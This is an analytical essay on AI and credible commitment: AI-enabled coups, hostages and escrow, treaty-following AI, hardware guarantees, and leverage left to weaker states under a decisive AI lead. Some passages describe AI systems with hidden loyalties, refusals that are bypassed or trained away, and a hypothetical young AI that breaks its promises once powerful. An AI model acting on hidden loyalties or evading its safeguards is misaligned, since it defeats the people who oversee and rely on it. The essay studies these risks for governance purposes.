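Courts and legislatures depend on people to carry out their decisions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that AI could make those people unnecessary. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to obey a ruler who goes too far. Advanced AI could do their work, and whoever controlled it would no longer need their consent. A head of government might deploy personally loyal AI systems, developers might build in secret loyalties that nobody notices until the systems are in wide use, or a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves. The paper argues that a very small group could seize power in these ways even in an established democracy.

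The history of such refusals supports part of their argument. North and Weingast think the opposition to Charles I would probably have failed in the 1640s if he had had a standing army like those of the French and Spanish kings. James II did have an army in 1688, but several senior officers, including John Churchill, went over to William of Orange, and James fled. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. An automated force under the plotters' control might have carried out the order.

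In Myerson's model, a leader who can replace any captain at no cost has no reason to pay any of them. In the example, he would keep the 75 a year that he now has to share. In Desierto and Koyama's *The political power of civil society*, ordinary citizens can remove a ruler only indirectly. Their discontent makes governing harder, and if it becomes hard enough, political insiders defect to the opposition. Automated officials could make discontent easier to manage, and would leave fewer insiders to defect.

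A secure lead over rival states would weaken the captains even if they remained human. Suppose they could desert their leader but not depose him. With even odds in each battle and a discount rate of 5%, Myerson's formula implies that he could credibly promise them at most 40% of his revenue if a challenger came every five years, and about 8% if one came every hundred years. A leader who expects no serious challenge has little reason to fear desertion, so only supporters who can remove him still restrain him.

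This would remove the protection foreigners get when people at home quarrel with the ruler. The hegemon at the start of this section would honour a share of 9 because its leaders feared losing 10 a year at home. If nobody at home could impose that loss, it would go back to honouring nothing.

One reply to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar is that a government cannot automate everything at once. In the meantime, it needs engineers, officers and legislators, who can demand safeguards in return for their help. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests that they should ask for lasting powers while they are still needed. But each of them may prefer to let others do the refusing, as Weingast's second group of citizens does.

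AI could also strengthen the people who check a government, for instance by helping a small legislative staff or a newspaper examine thousands of official decisions. Davidson and his co-authors recommend giving several independent bodies access to advanced systems. They also want developers to design AI that refuses to help with a coup, and outsiders to audit it for hidden loyalties. These measures would replace some of the refusals that people now provide, but they need enforcing too, because a ruler who could change the systems' instructions in private could remove the safeguard.

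In Greif and Rubin's account of 1688, Parliament prevailed without an army. If they are right, military force was not decisive, and a ruler with obedient machines might still need people to regard him as legitimate. That need protects people largely because soldiers and officials obey a legitimate ruler more readily than a usurper. Legitimacy would matter less to a ruler who no longer needed their obedience, although he might still want the public's approval for its own sake.

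Governments can weaken insiders without AI. In February 2026 the American government's personnel office issued a rule that makes it easier to dismiss officials in posts that influence policy, about 50,000 by its own estimate. The administration says this makes officials more accountable to an elected president. Critics fear officials will stop objecting to unlawful orders, just as judges might have stopped objecting when a king could dismiss them.

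AI companies have also become insiders. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. A supplier's refusal restrains a government only if other suppliers also refuse or the government cannot easily do without that supplier.

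James II and the Soviet hardliners failed because they needed the cooperation of many people, and enough of them refused. After Trump and Xi met in November 2026, Bessent described an understanding that humans would take part in every military decision made with AI. This understanding would not by itself keep many insiders in a position to refuse, because one loyal officer could satisfy it by approving thousands of machine decisions.

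## Hostages, escrow and AI systems as guarantees

A ruler who no longer needs partners abroad or officials at home loses little by breaking a promise. Before he reaches that position, he can arrange to be penalized if he breaks his word, or give up the means of doing harm. Strategists and economists have studied both options for decades, and AI researchers now ask whether AI systems could make them more reliable.

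### Why a bargainer may want to be bound

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, explained how people can gain by limiting their own choices. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now leave him worse off than not buying, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

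The seller's one way out is to offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third person would get nothing. A commitment is therefore weak if the people who can release its maker can be bribed or pressured into doing so. A hegemon that gave its guarantee to a dependent ally to hold could probably persuade the ally to give it back.

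Schelling observes that companies benefit from the right to be sued, because few people would lend to a company that no court could force to repay. A hegemon can sign a treaty, but it cannot easily give others an effective right to sue. Schelling's examples suggest two substitutes. A prisoner who wants his kidnapper to trust his silence could commit a crime in the kidnapper's presence, which would give the kidnapper something to reveal if the prisoner talked. Two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes might have to make the island useless, so that neither is tempted to break the agreement.

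### What a hostage has to be worth

Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) applied this idea to trade between companies, which can protect a deal by exchanging something that each would lose if it cheated. His *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) argued more generally that companies safeguard their contracts more through their own arrangements than through courts. The ideal hostage matters a great deal to the giver but very little to the holder. In Williamson's best-known illustration, a king who has to give up one of two daughters he loves equally should send the plainer one, because the captor will be less tempted to keep her.

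Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, works out how much a hostage has to be worth. In the trust game described earlier, a superior gets 1 by honouring a partner's trust and 2 by abusing it. The superior will honour that trust even in a single meeting if it has posted a hostage that it values at more than 1 and would lose by cheating. The partner need not value the hostage at all.

For a hegemon that makes a promise every year, let H be the value to it of something the others hold, which it loses at once if it reneges. The condition for a self-enforcing promise becomes

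c ≤ d(v − w) + (1 − d)H.

When d = 0.9, every 100 in hostage value adds 10 a year to the largest share the hegemon will honour. A hegemon that needs nothing from the others (v = w) would honour no promise without a hostage, but it would honour a share of 20 a year if the others held something worth 200 to it.

This arrangement can fail as the hegemon's income grows. Suppose it promises a fifth of its yearly income, posts a hostage worth 200, and then becomes much richer.

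| Yearly income | Promised share | Hostage needed | Share of income that a hostage of 200 secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 200 | 20% |
| 200 | 40 | 400 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 0.2% |

The hostage keeps its value and would still secure a fixed delivery of 20 a year, but it fails because the amount promised has grown a hundredfold. A promise not to dominate others has the same problem, since the more powerful a state becomes, the more it could take from them. The others could ask for a hostage of 20,000 at the start, but the hegemon does not have 20,000 yet. Forethought makes the same point about private wagers on future wealth, since an escrow account cannot hold what nobody owns yet.

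Large hostages also carry a risk for the giver. In Raub's simplest model, the giver does not care how valuable the hostage is, because it never expects to lose it. Raub finds this implausible, and his fuller model allows for things going wrong by chance. If there were a 1% chance each year that the holder would keep a hostage worth 200 by mistake, the hegemon would lose an average of 2 a year, a tenth of the share the hostage supports.

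The holder must also be willing to carry out the threat. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells how King Stephen of England, during the twelfth-century civil war, held John Marshal's young son William as security for the surrender of a castle. John used the delay to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to kill William. He had overestimated how much the hostage mattered to John, and he had threatened a punishment that would gain him nothing. Money avoids the second problem because the holder is glad to keep it, but the holder may then invent a breach.

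### Costs that an aggressive state would also pay

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". They sort the possible measures by when the state incurs a loss and whether the loss depends on its conduct.

| Measure | How it works | Example | Does it restrain an aggressive state? |
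|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A loss that follows only if the state breaks its word | Damage to reputation after a public promise | Yes, if the loss is at least as large as the gain from domination |
| Sunk cost | Paid at the start, whatever happens later | Expense of mobilising troops | No |
| Instalment cost | Paid later, whatever the state does | Upkeep of a foreign base | No |
| Reducible cost | Paid at the start and recovered through good conduct | Deposit in escrow | Yes, if the deposit is at least as large as the gain |
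| Foreclosure guarantee | Removes the means of breaking the promise | Weapon that cannot strike first | Yes, if the state cannot undo it or get round it |

Sunk and instalment costs fail for a reason specific to this situation. Suppose a preventive war would cost the leading state 30, and domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would spend up to 30 on a display of goodwill to avoid the war. The aggressive government would spend up to 130, because it would also be protecting its chance to dominate. It could therefore match any display the restrained government would make, so a rival would learn nothing from the display.

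A penalty of 100 or more for breaking the promise would restrain both governments, but the rival still would not know which one it faced. If the penalty were only 90, an aggressive government would make the promise, wait, and then break it. Patell and Guest show that a rival can use a penalty to tell the two apart only if an aggressive government would rather fight early than hold an advantage it never uses.

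They describe two difficulties that affect all the measures. The *power shift problem* is that costs which look heavy today may look light to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger, as the table of hostages illustrates. The *type shift problem* is that a restrained government may not stay restrained. Suppose that a preventive war would also cost the rival 30 and that domination would cost it 100. Even if the present government were certainly restrained, the rival would hold back only if it put the chance of a change to an unrestrained one at 30% or less.

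Patell and Guest suggest several steps that need no new technology. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, give Congress more information about secret weapons programmes, or require consultation before any use of force. Older war powers bills would need new wording. One introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and last only an afternoon. Covert action is another gap, because in extraordinary circumstances the president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders. These steps mostly increase what a president would lose at home by breaking a promise, and they could also alarm rivals by suggesting that new weapons were close.

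### Rules written into AI systems

A *model specification* sets out how a developer wants its AI system to behave, and the developer trains the system to follow it. The United States has already pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty in the United Nations Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972. Patell and Guest propose writing that principle into the specifications of American systems. A modest version of the rule would be a signal, which the government could strengthen by requiring a public process for any change and an audit whenever somebody removed the rule. An ambitious version, covering every American system without exception, would be a foreclosure guarantee.

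Related proposals would have AI agents obey the law in general (*law-following AI*) or particular treaties (*treaty-following AI*). They rely on the fact that states and companies act only through agents. Suppose two AI companies agree to split their future profits. One company's AI might set up a separate agent that earned money and sent it straight to the shareholders, bypassing the company and leaving the partner nothing to claim. If both companies could use only agents that refused to evade the agreement, each would have more reason to sign it.

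An AI system that obeys a treaty binds a dominant power only as tightly as the treaty does. If it followed the North Atlantic Treaty to the letter, it would let the United States leave on a year's notice. Under the USMCA, it would have to decide how to apply a clause that allows each party whatever measures it "considers necessary" for its security. States that relied on such systems would need stricter treaties than they usually get and an agreed way to settle disputes over meaning.

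The systems also have to follow their specifications. In February 2026 Patell and Guest still called reliable refusal an unsolved technical problem, because users have repeatedly got AI systems to do things that their developers meant to prevent. Anyone who holds a model's *weights*, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can also remove its refusals cheaply with further training. Rivals would therefore have to check the version in use as well as the one they originally inspected. They would also have to check systems outside government. According to research that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power.

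Even a system that never disobeyed its rules could help its owner evade them. It might refuse to design a weapon but make a discovery in materials science that human engineers turned into one. Forbidding such research would also block many useful inventions. A system might also help build a successor without those rules. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to help only with successors that keep the guarantee. This would be very hard to achieve and could be dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong. Somebody could also use the same technique to make bad principles permanent.

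Hardware limits would not depend on a model's refusals. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEGs, are proposed mechanisms on AI chips that could prevent the chips from running systems with certain capabilities. Their designers have estimated that the technology might take several years to develop. A state could also evade them by using other chips in a secret data centre, so rivals of the United States would have to track large amounts of computing power there.

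### Escrow, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest discuss three drastic devices for cases where war looms and milder steps have failed. The simplest is escrow, in which an independent party holds American assets and returns them only if the United States keeps its promise. A deposit with a fixed return date protects rivals until that date, which could give them time to catch up or negotiate a new order. However, an aggressive government could wait to break its promise until it had the deposit back.

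Computer chips might serve as a deposit with no end date. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control, keep using them remotely, and lose them if it attacked anyone. If the deposit were a fixed share of its chips, it would grow with American computing power, unlike a fixed sum of money. The United States might still build so many chips at home that it could spare the ones abroad, or use its new military power to take them back. But the host could destroy the chips as soon as an attack began, so to keep them the United States would have to strike the host and the victim at the same time, which is harder than striking the victim alone.

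*Active shields*, which Eric Drexler proposed in 1986, are weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. A country armed with them alone could defend itself but could not strike first. Rivals would need to know that the weapons had this limit, that they made up most of the arsenal, and that the owner was not building unrestricted replacements. The owner must also be unable to trick the weapons into detecting an attack that isn't happening, and its rivals must be unable to hide a real one. Each side would have a reason to argue for a test that it secretly knew how to cheat. Patell and Guest think a narrower limit might be easier to agree on, such as a missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace, because the missile only needs to determine its location.

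States already put locks on nuclear weapons so that an officer cannot fire one without authorisation. These locks show that a state can restrict the use of its own weapons, but they do not bind the state itself, because it keeps the codes.

Under *automatic degradation*, a first strike would automatically lock or destroy the attacker's own assets, for example by cutting off power to its military data centres. The more severe the penalty, the more the owner of the assets would worry that an enemy could trigger it with false evidence. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This automatic penalty applied only to Iran, the weaker side. The United States faced no automatic penalty when it left the agreement in 2018,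 but the sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025.

Patell and Guest think it would be difficult to reassure a rival that is very confident the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it, though perhaps feasible if the United States combined a major policy effort with technical breakthroughs. If the rival has realistic doubts on both points, they think restraint could be particularly effective, especially when the United States combines several measures that would be too weak alone.

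The earlier example, in which a rival attacks if the risk exceeds 30%, shows how much the doubts matter. Suppose the rival sees an even chance that the United States will gain the advantage, and a 70% chance that it would then trample others. The overall risk is 35%, so the rival attacks. Measures that lowered the 70% to 50% would reduce the risk to 25% and prevent the war. If the rival were certain the advantage was coming, the same measures would leave the risk at 50%, and preventing the war would require lowering the 70% to 30%. Patell and Guest consider it very unlikely that the United States would accept escrow, shields or automatic penalties today, and they are not sure that it should.

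### Keeping two powers in balance

Forethought expects two great powers to gain by agreeing early to share future resources, and it has looked for ways to enforce such an agreement. It suggests that the United States and China could grow in proportion to each other, each ready to retaliate if the other grew too fast. This would work if each side could observe the other's capabilities, no single breach were decisive, and both cared enough about future cooperation. In the condition for a self-enforcing promise, balanced growth keeps each power's breakdown payoff (w) below what it gets by cooperating (v).

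Secrecy is the main weakness of an agreement to limit growth. Suppose both powers agree to grow by 10% a year, but one secretly doubles its capabilities every year. It would be about 1.8 times as strong as the other after one year and 3.3 times after two. If a threefold lead were decisive, the other power would have less than two years to notice and respond. Forethought accepts that a power might fairly easily build up the crucial technologies in secret. The two sides could gain time by keeping open a way to disable each other's systems, much as the 1972 missile-defence treaty kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other.

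Each power could also hand some decisions to AI systems that would retaliate even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. Unlike King Stephen, such a system would not hold back on moral grounds. Forethought compares the idea to Dead Hand, the Soviet system for launching a nuclear response, but expects AI to be able to answer a small breach with a small punishment. Or a power could install systems that would damage its own assets if it broke its promises. In both cases the other side would have to check that the system did what its owner claimed, which is about as hard as checking the owner's conduct directly.

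Forethought's most ambitious suggestion is that the two powers jointly build a third force, controlled by AI systems bound to the terms of the agreement. This force would be a sovereign in Hobbes's sense. Until now, any enforcer strong enough to be useful has also been worth capturing. Forethought thinks that jointly designed AI systems could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify, which would reduce the risk of capture. The force would also have to grow as fast as the powers it policed, or one of them could eventually ignore it.

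The powers could instead merge some of their functions, as the members of the European Union did with trade policy and, in many cases, currency. They might develop the most advanced AI jointly, so that neither had a complete system of its own. A power that broke away would lose the shared functions, at least until it rebuilt the missing parts. Forethought is more hopeful than not that these arrangements would work, but it is unsure and warns that leaders may find them too strange to rely on. The arrangements suit two powers that start out roughly equal. Weaker states facing a power already far ahead would have little to threaten it with if balanced growth failed.

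### When the checker is less capable than the checked

Most of these proposals assume that somebody can find out what an AI system will do. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* examines how advanced AI systems might make believable commitments to one another when none of them dominates. Early writers on AI safety often imagined that such systems would read each other's code, but modern systems are produced by large-scale training and are hard for their makers to interpret. A system could redesign itself to be easier to read, but it might first change something in its surroundings that would let it cheat later.

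A far more capable system could act as an arbitrator and judge whether the others were sincere. Leskelä doubts that even such a system would find this easy, since scientists have mapped all 302 neurons of a small worm and still cannot explain most of its behaviour. The arbitrator would have to infer honesty partly from each system's history and from small inconsistencies in its conduct, and running it would take a lot of computing power. Systems might also vouch for one another. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because they have worked together, A and C could make agreements through B.

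Some other approaches do not require reading an AI system's mind. A simple automatic device can be transparent, but it may respond to a false alarm and cannot represent a complicated agreement. A system could delegate the bargaining to another system with different goals, but it would still have to prove that the other system really had those goals. Repeated dealings provide only limited evidence when the stakes are rising, for the same reason that a rising state's record of keeping promises does. Leskelä concludes that every approach has potentially serious drawbacks, but that different approaches might make up for each other's weaknesses.

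Her reasoning has an implication for a hegemon that she does not discuss. If the hegemon has the most capable AI, the weaker states have no better system to judge that AI. They would have to pool enough resources to build an arbitrator or accept one from the hegemon, and they would have little reason to trust the hegemon's arbitrator.

Leskelä finds that cooperative commitments have an advantage over threats, because checking a commitment takes effort from both sides. A rival that hoped for reassurance would gladly help, but a victim of extortion has no reason to help confirm that the threat is genuine. Simple devices, however, suit destructive threats better than they suit complex contracts. Engineers could more easily build a switch that cuts off a hegemon's data centres after an attack than a machine that makes it deliver a fair share of new medicines every year. Guarantees of this sort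 may therefore do more to protect weaker states from attack than to secure the benefits they were promised.

### When the others have to insist

The devices differ in who controls them and in how often the others would have to renew their demands.

| Device | Who can alter it | Who can check it | What the hegemon loses by replacing it | When the others must insist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money or chips held abroad | The holder, or a hegemon able to seize them | The holder, easily | The deposit | At each increase in the hegemon's wealth |
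| Rules in a model specification | The developer or its government | Inspectors with access to the version in use | Very little | At each new model |
| Limits built into chips | The chipmaker | Inspectors, for the chips they know about | Time and money spent on other chips | At each new generation of chips |
| Active shields | The military that owns them | Inspectors with access to the weapons | The expense of a second arsenal | Before unrestricted weapons exist, and whenever the arsenal changes |
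| Automatic penalties | Whoever controls the trigger | Inspectors who can test the trigger | The locked assets, unless it already has substitutes | At each major new system |
| Jointly built enforcer | Neither power alone, if the design holds | Both builders | Whatever the enforcer can destroy | At the start, and as the powers grow |

A rule in a model specification would be among the easiest devices to install and to remove. An enforcer would be the hardest to remove, but two rivals would first have to trust each other enough to arm it. All the devices need attention after the leading state has pulled ahead, when other states may no longer be able to demand it.

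Before that point, the leading state has its own reason to agree. In the example at the start, it got 80 if the others believed its promise and 70 if they resisted, so it could spend up to 10 on devices that made the promise believable without ending up worse off. But a device that takes several years to develop does not help if the lead arrives sooner.

Schelling advises people who distrust each other to divide an exchange into steps. If two people have each agreed to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does the same, they can give small amounts in turn, so neither ever risks more than one instalment. A rival could likewise close one laboratory each time the leading state sent a batch of chips abroad. Once the last laboratory had closed, however, the leading state would have no reason to send another batch. The chips already abroad would have to guarantee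 all its remaining promises, and by then losing them might hardly matter to it.

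## What leverage would survive a decisive AI lead

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among people but were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought people would have a duty of humanity to treat them gently but would owe them no justice. They could own nothing securely, since "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

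Hume believed that rules of justice bind people only because they are useful. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would need property. If one group could take whatever it wanted from a weaker group without ever suffering for it, the stronger group would gain nothing by respecting the weaker group's property. *Hume on Resentment* interprets him as requiring that the parties be roughly equal in their ability to make each other feel their resentment. The weaker group in this example lacks *residual leverage*, meaning anything it could still give, withhold or inflict that matters to the stronger side.

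Hume thought humans would owe gentle treatment, but not justice, to rational creatures too weak to resist them, and he knew that even gentle treatment could fail. Europeans were so much stronger than Native Americans, he wrote, that they were tempted to see them as people see animals, and threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". Whether a decisive lead in AI would put other states in the creatures' position depends on how much those states could still help or harm the leader.

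### Whether human work would still be worth buying

Thompson (2025) argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that even an AI far stronger than humanity and indifferent to human welfare would usually not take everything. In his models the AI wants zinc, which people own, and he weakens the people's position step by step.

- If people can punish theft, and punishing it is better for them than putting up with it, the AI buys the zinc.
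- If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. The AI then *skims*, taking little enough that they stay.
- If people have nowhere to go, the AI taxes them, leaving enough for them to keep producing.
- If the AI has only one chance to take anything, people can refuse to produce more than they need for themselves. The AI then has to pay for zinc in advance, because it can't steal what nobody has made.

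The third case resembles a hegemon without rivals. Let S be what the AI gets in a year by taking everything, T what it gets each year by taxing, and s what it gets in each year after a theft, when people have less reason to produce. If d is its discount factor, taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − d) and stealing is worth S + ds/(1 − d). The AI taxes if

d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

This is the condition for a self-enforcing promise, written with different letters. S − T is the share left to the people, S is the payoff with their full cooperation, and s is the breakdown payoff. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 20, people keep 60 a year as long as d is at least 0.75. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, since a digital system can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He adds that it might bind itself to a fixed tax schedule to encourage people to produce more.

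The credit model has a weaker requirement. Suppose buying zinc is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 4. If the AI values a later delivery at least 40% as much as an immediate one, it will pay in advance. Thompson takes the idea from Peter Leeson's study of producers who dealt with bandits this way in late precolonial west central Africa.

Thompson concludes that complete confiscation requires that people can neither punish nor escape the AI, and that the AI cares little about the future. But his models also need human production to remain valuable. If machines on the seized land could make nearly as much zinc as people did, s might be 90 instead of 20, and with d = 0.9 the largest share the AI would leave people would fall from 72 to 9. If the machines made more than people did, no amount of patience on the AI's part would protect them. Threatening to stop producing would also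 fail, because an AI with its own supply would lose nothing by ignoring the threat.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI. He says it would have little reason to steal, and that if its activities harmed people, they could pay it to do less harm. People could pay it only if they had something it wanted.

### The land and energy that people use

Thompson expects human work to stay valuable because of *comparative advantage*, a principle economists trace to David Ricardo. Suppose that in an hour a data centre and its robots can make either 100 engineering designs or 20 tonnes of zinc, while a group of workers can make either 1 design or 5 tonnes. The machines could make 5 designs in the time they take to produce a tonne of zinc, whereas the workers could make only a fifth of a design in the time they take. If the workers sell zinc at one design per tonne, both sides gain, even though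 the machines are faster at making both. Thompson suggests that a superintelligence might leave zinc to people and keep its computing power for problems such as interstellar engineering.

The workers also need land, food and electricity. Suppose their zinc is worth 30 a year to the AI, but machines could produce 100 with the same land and energy. If the workers' property is secure, the AI can rent the land from them, and they might live well without working. But if the AI can take the land, it gains far more that way than by buying the zinc. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that comparative advantage gives people no extra security unless guarantees already protect them. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that anyone who can force people to work doesn't have to compensate them.

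Yudkowsky makes the same objection with an analogy in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's output, and the same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Trading with a superintelligence for that sunlight would be like trying to sell Arnault a biscuit for $77, when he might enjoy the biscuit but can buy one elsewhere for much less.

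American farms had about 25 million horses and mules around 1918 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs, but tractors did more work and did not need fields of oats. A comment on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that, similarly, the resources that would have sustained people could produce more AI labour instead.

All of this assumes machines that can do everything people do with fewer resources. Until such machines exist, weaker states would keep some leverage through work that machines do badly, though they would lose it one occupation at a time. A state that controls AI, unlike an AI, also has human customers, and some of them might keep paying for foreign music, sport, travel or cooking because people provide it. If that demand were worth 2 a year to a hegemon with an income of 10,000, the hegemon would honour a share of at most 1.8. Even that might be a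 good income for a small country.

### From an AI to the state that controls one

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes an imagined young AI that people could still shut down. The AI offers to devote a good part of the universe's resources to human welfare if they let it grow into a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence, would refuse because they think the AI would have no sense of honour and, once it was powerful, no practical reason to keep its promise.

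Yudkowsky and Soares explain human honour as a shortcut. The benefits of a good reputation come only in the distant future, and natural selection could more easily give people a general dislike of cheating than an instinct to cheat exactly when it was safe. They doubt that AI training would produce the same shortcut. That doubt does not apply to a state, whose leaders and voters are human, but they note that honour towards strangers is not universal and often disappears when one side is much stronger.

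The United States kept its promise of land to the Lakota for about as long as they could fight for it. In 1868, after a war in which the Lakota forced the army to abandon its forts along a trail to the Montana goldfields, the United States guaranteed them the Black Hills. Prospectors then found gold there. By 1877 the army had broken Lakota resistance, and Congress took the hills. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, which the Lakota have refused because they want the land.

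The practical part of the argument applies equally to a state that nobody can punish and that needs nothing from other states. Thompson's argument about patience fits states less well, because their leaders are mortal and often face elections.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, in principle, if the weaker side could tell which partners would keep their word, it would deal only with them, giving a powerful partner a reason to keep its own. With colleagues they built a program called FairBot that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. They proved that any two versions of FairBot cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. But people cannot prove what an AI will decide in the future this way, and a weak AI cannot make promises on behalf of the stronger system it will become.

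Governments cannot make promises on behalf of their successors either, and nobody can prove what a cabinet will decide in ten years. But a state usually changes more slowly and more visibly than an AI that can rewrite itself. Outsiders can watch a state's elections, budgets and court cases, though they learn less about the future this way than they would from a proof.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses Fearon's approach to ask whether AI systems of roughly human power would fight humanity. He gives three reasons to expect bargaining to fail.

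| Reason for war | Why Goldstein expects it between AI systems and people | Does it apply between states? |
|---|---|---|
| Each side misjudges the other's strength | AI abilities are hard to measure, and the two may analyse the same information differently | Yes, if a state's strength comes from AI that its rivals cannot test |
| Power shifts quickly | More data and computing power may bring sudden jumps in ability, and AI may improve itself | Yes, for a state that owns such systems |
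| The sides lack natural limits to agree on | AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory to spare in return | Mostly not, since both states have all three |

Goldstein's analysis excludes AI systems that are dramatically stronger than humans. He explains that models of bargaining do not describe people who step on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap widens. Once the stronger side loses nothing by fighting, it has no reason to offer more than the weaker side could have kept in a war, which at that point may be nothing. A state with a decisive lead would be closer to this position than to any that Goldstein models.

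### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Nuclear-armed states can threaten harm even if they have nothing to sell. Their deterrent rests on the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating attack of their own, called a *second strike*. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it undermined this ability.

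AI might undermine nuclear deterrence by locating submarines and missile launchers, disabling the networks through which leaders order a launch, or making missile defence far better. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two outcomes. Under "subnuclear dominance", the leading state could subdue its rivals in every way except that it would still fear their nuclear weapons. Under a "strategic monopoly", it would no longer have to fear those weapons.

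Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the second outcome. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his prediction that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile an opponent has. He also thinks that if AI progress becomes explosive, a lead of only months could be decisive.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment disagree. They argue in an interview summarised by 80,000 Hours (*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, 2026) that even a first strike that was 95% effective would not change the stakes. Such a strike against 600 warheads, roughly China's arsenal in 2025, would leave 30. For a 99% chance that none of the 600 got through, the attacker would have to reduce each warhead's chance of getting through to about 1 in 60,000, if each succeeds or fails independently.

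Those chances may not be independent. An attack on the command network might stop every launch or none. If it had a 95% chance of working, the attacker would face a 5% chance that all 600 warheads would be launched. Nobody could rehearse the attack against the real network, so a cautious leader might not trust the 95% estimate.

Patell and Guest base their doubts about a decisive advantage on Winter-Levy and Lalwani, a RAND study by Jim Mitre and co-authors (2025), and forthcoming work by Coates. Writers who take the threat more seriously often stress speed. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead could endanger the balance that has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s. A successful first strike could start and finish a war within hours, leaving the defender at the attacker's mercy.

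Nuclear forces change slowly. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, plans to finish it in 2031, and expects to use the class until late in the century. OpenAI's *International security* considers a scenario in which AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030. The next ten years would then bring a century of progress at the old pace, and the newest submarines would face sensors that nobody had planned for.

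Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could open periods of vulnerability before states had time to adapt, so much of the disagreement is about whether one state's discoveries would come faster than another's countermeasures. The sceptics' case is helped by the fact that the stronger state would need near-perfect success, since a single failure could destroy several cities. But a weaker state might make concessions merely because it was unsure of its own deterrent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that merely appearing able to find an adversary's nuclear forces might be enough to undermine deterrence.

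Weaker states could respond in dangerous ways. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) says that fear of falling behind might lead a nuclear power to adopt launch on warning, firing before incoming missiles land. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that states losing ground might let machines decide when to launch, as the Soviet Dead Hand system partly did. Either step would preserve their leverage but raise the risk of an unintended war. If a false alarm had a 1% chance of starting one each year, the chance over twenty years would be about 18%.

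Even a secure deterrent protects a state only against extreme harm. Suppose a hegemon stops delivering medicines in the tenth year of an agreement. A nuclear-armed partner could threaten to attack, but the hegemon would not believe the threat, because carrying it out would lead to the partner's own destruction. Nuclear weapons can therefore help enforce a promise not to conquer a country, but hardly a promise to share with it. Only nine states have them, and the others would depend on an ally's willingness to use its own.

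### How far ahead the leader is, and for how long

The United States has so far led China in AI by a matter of months. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Early in 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023.

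These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Companies may keep stronger systems for themselves, and a country with more chips can run more copies of a model, even if its rival has an equally good one. A gap in months also doesn't show how much power the leader has. When progress is steady, a rival seven months behind has nearly the same technology. If Aschenbrenner is right about explosive progress, the same seven months could separate roughly human-level systems from far more capable ones.

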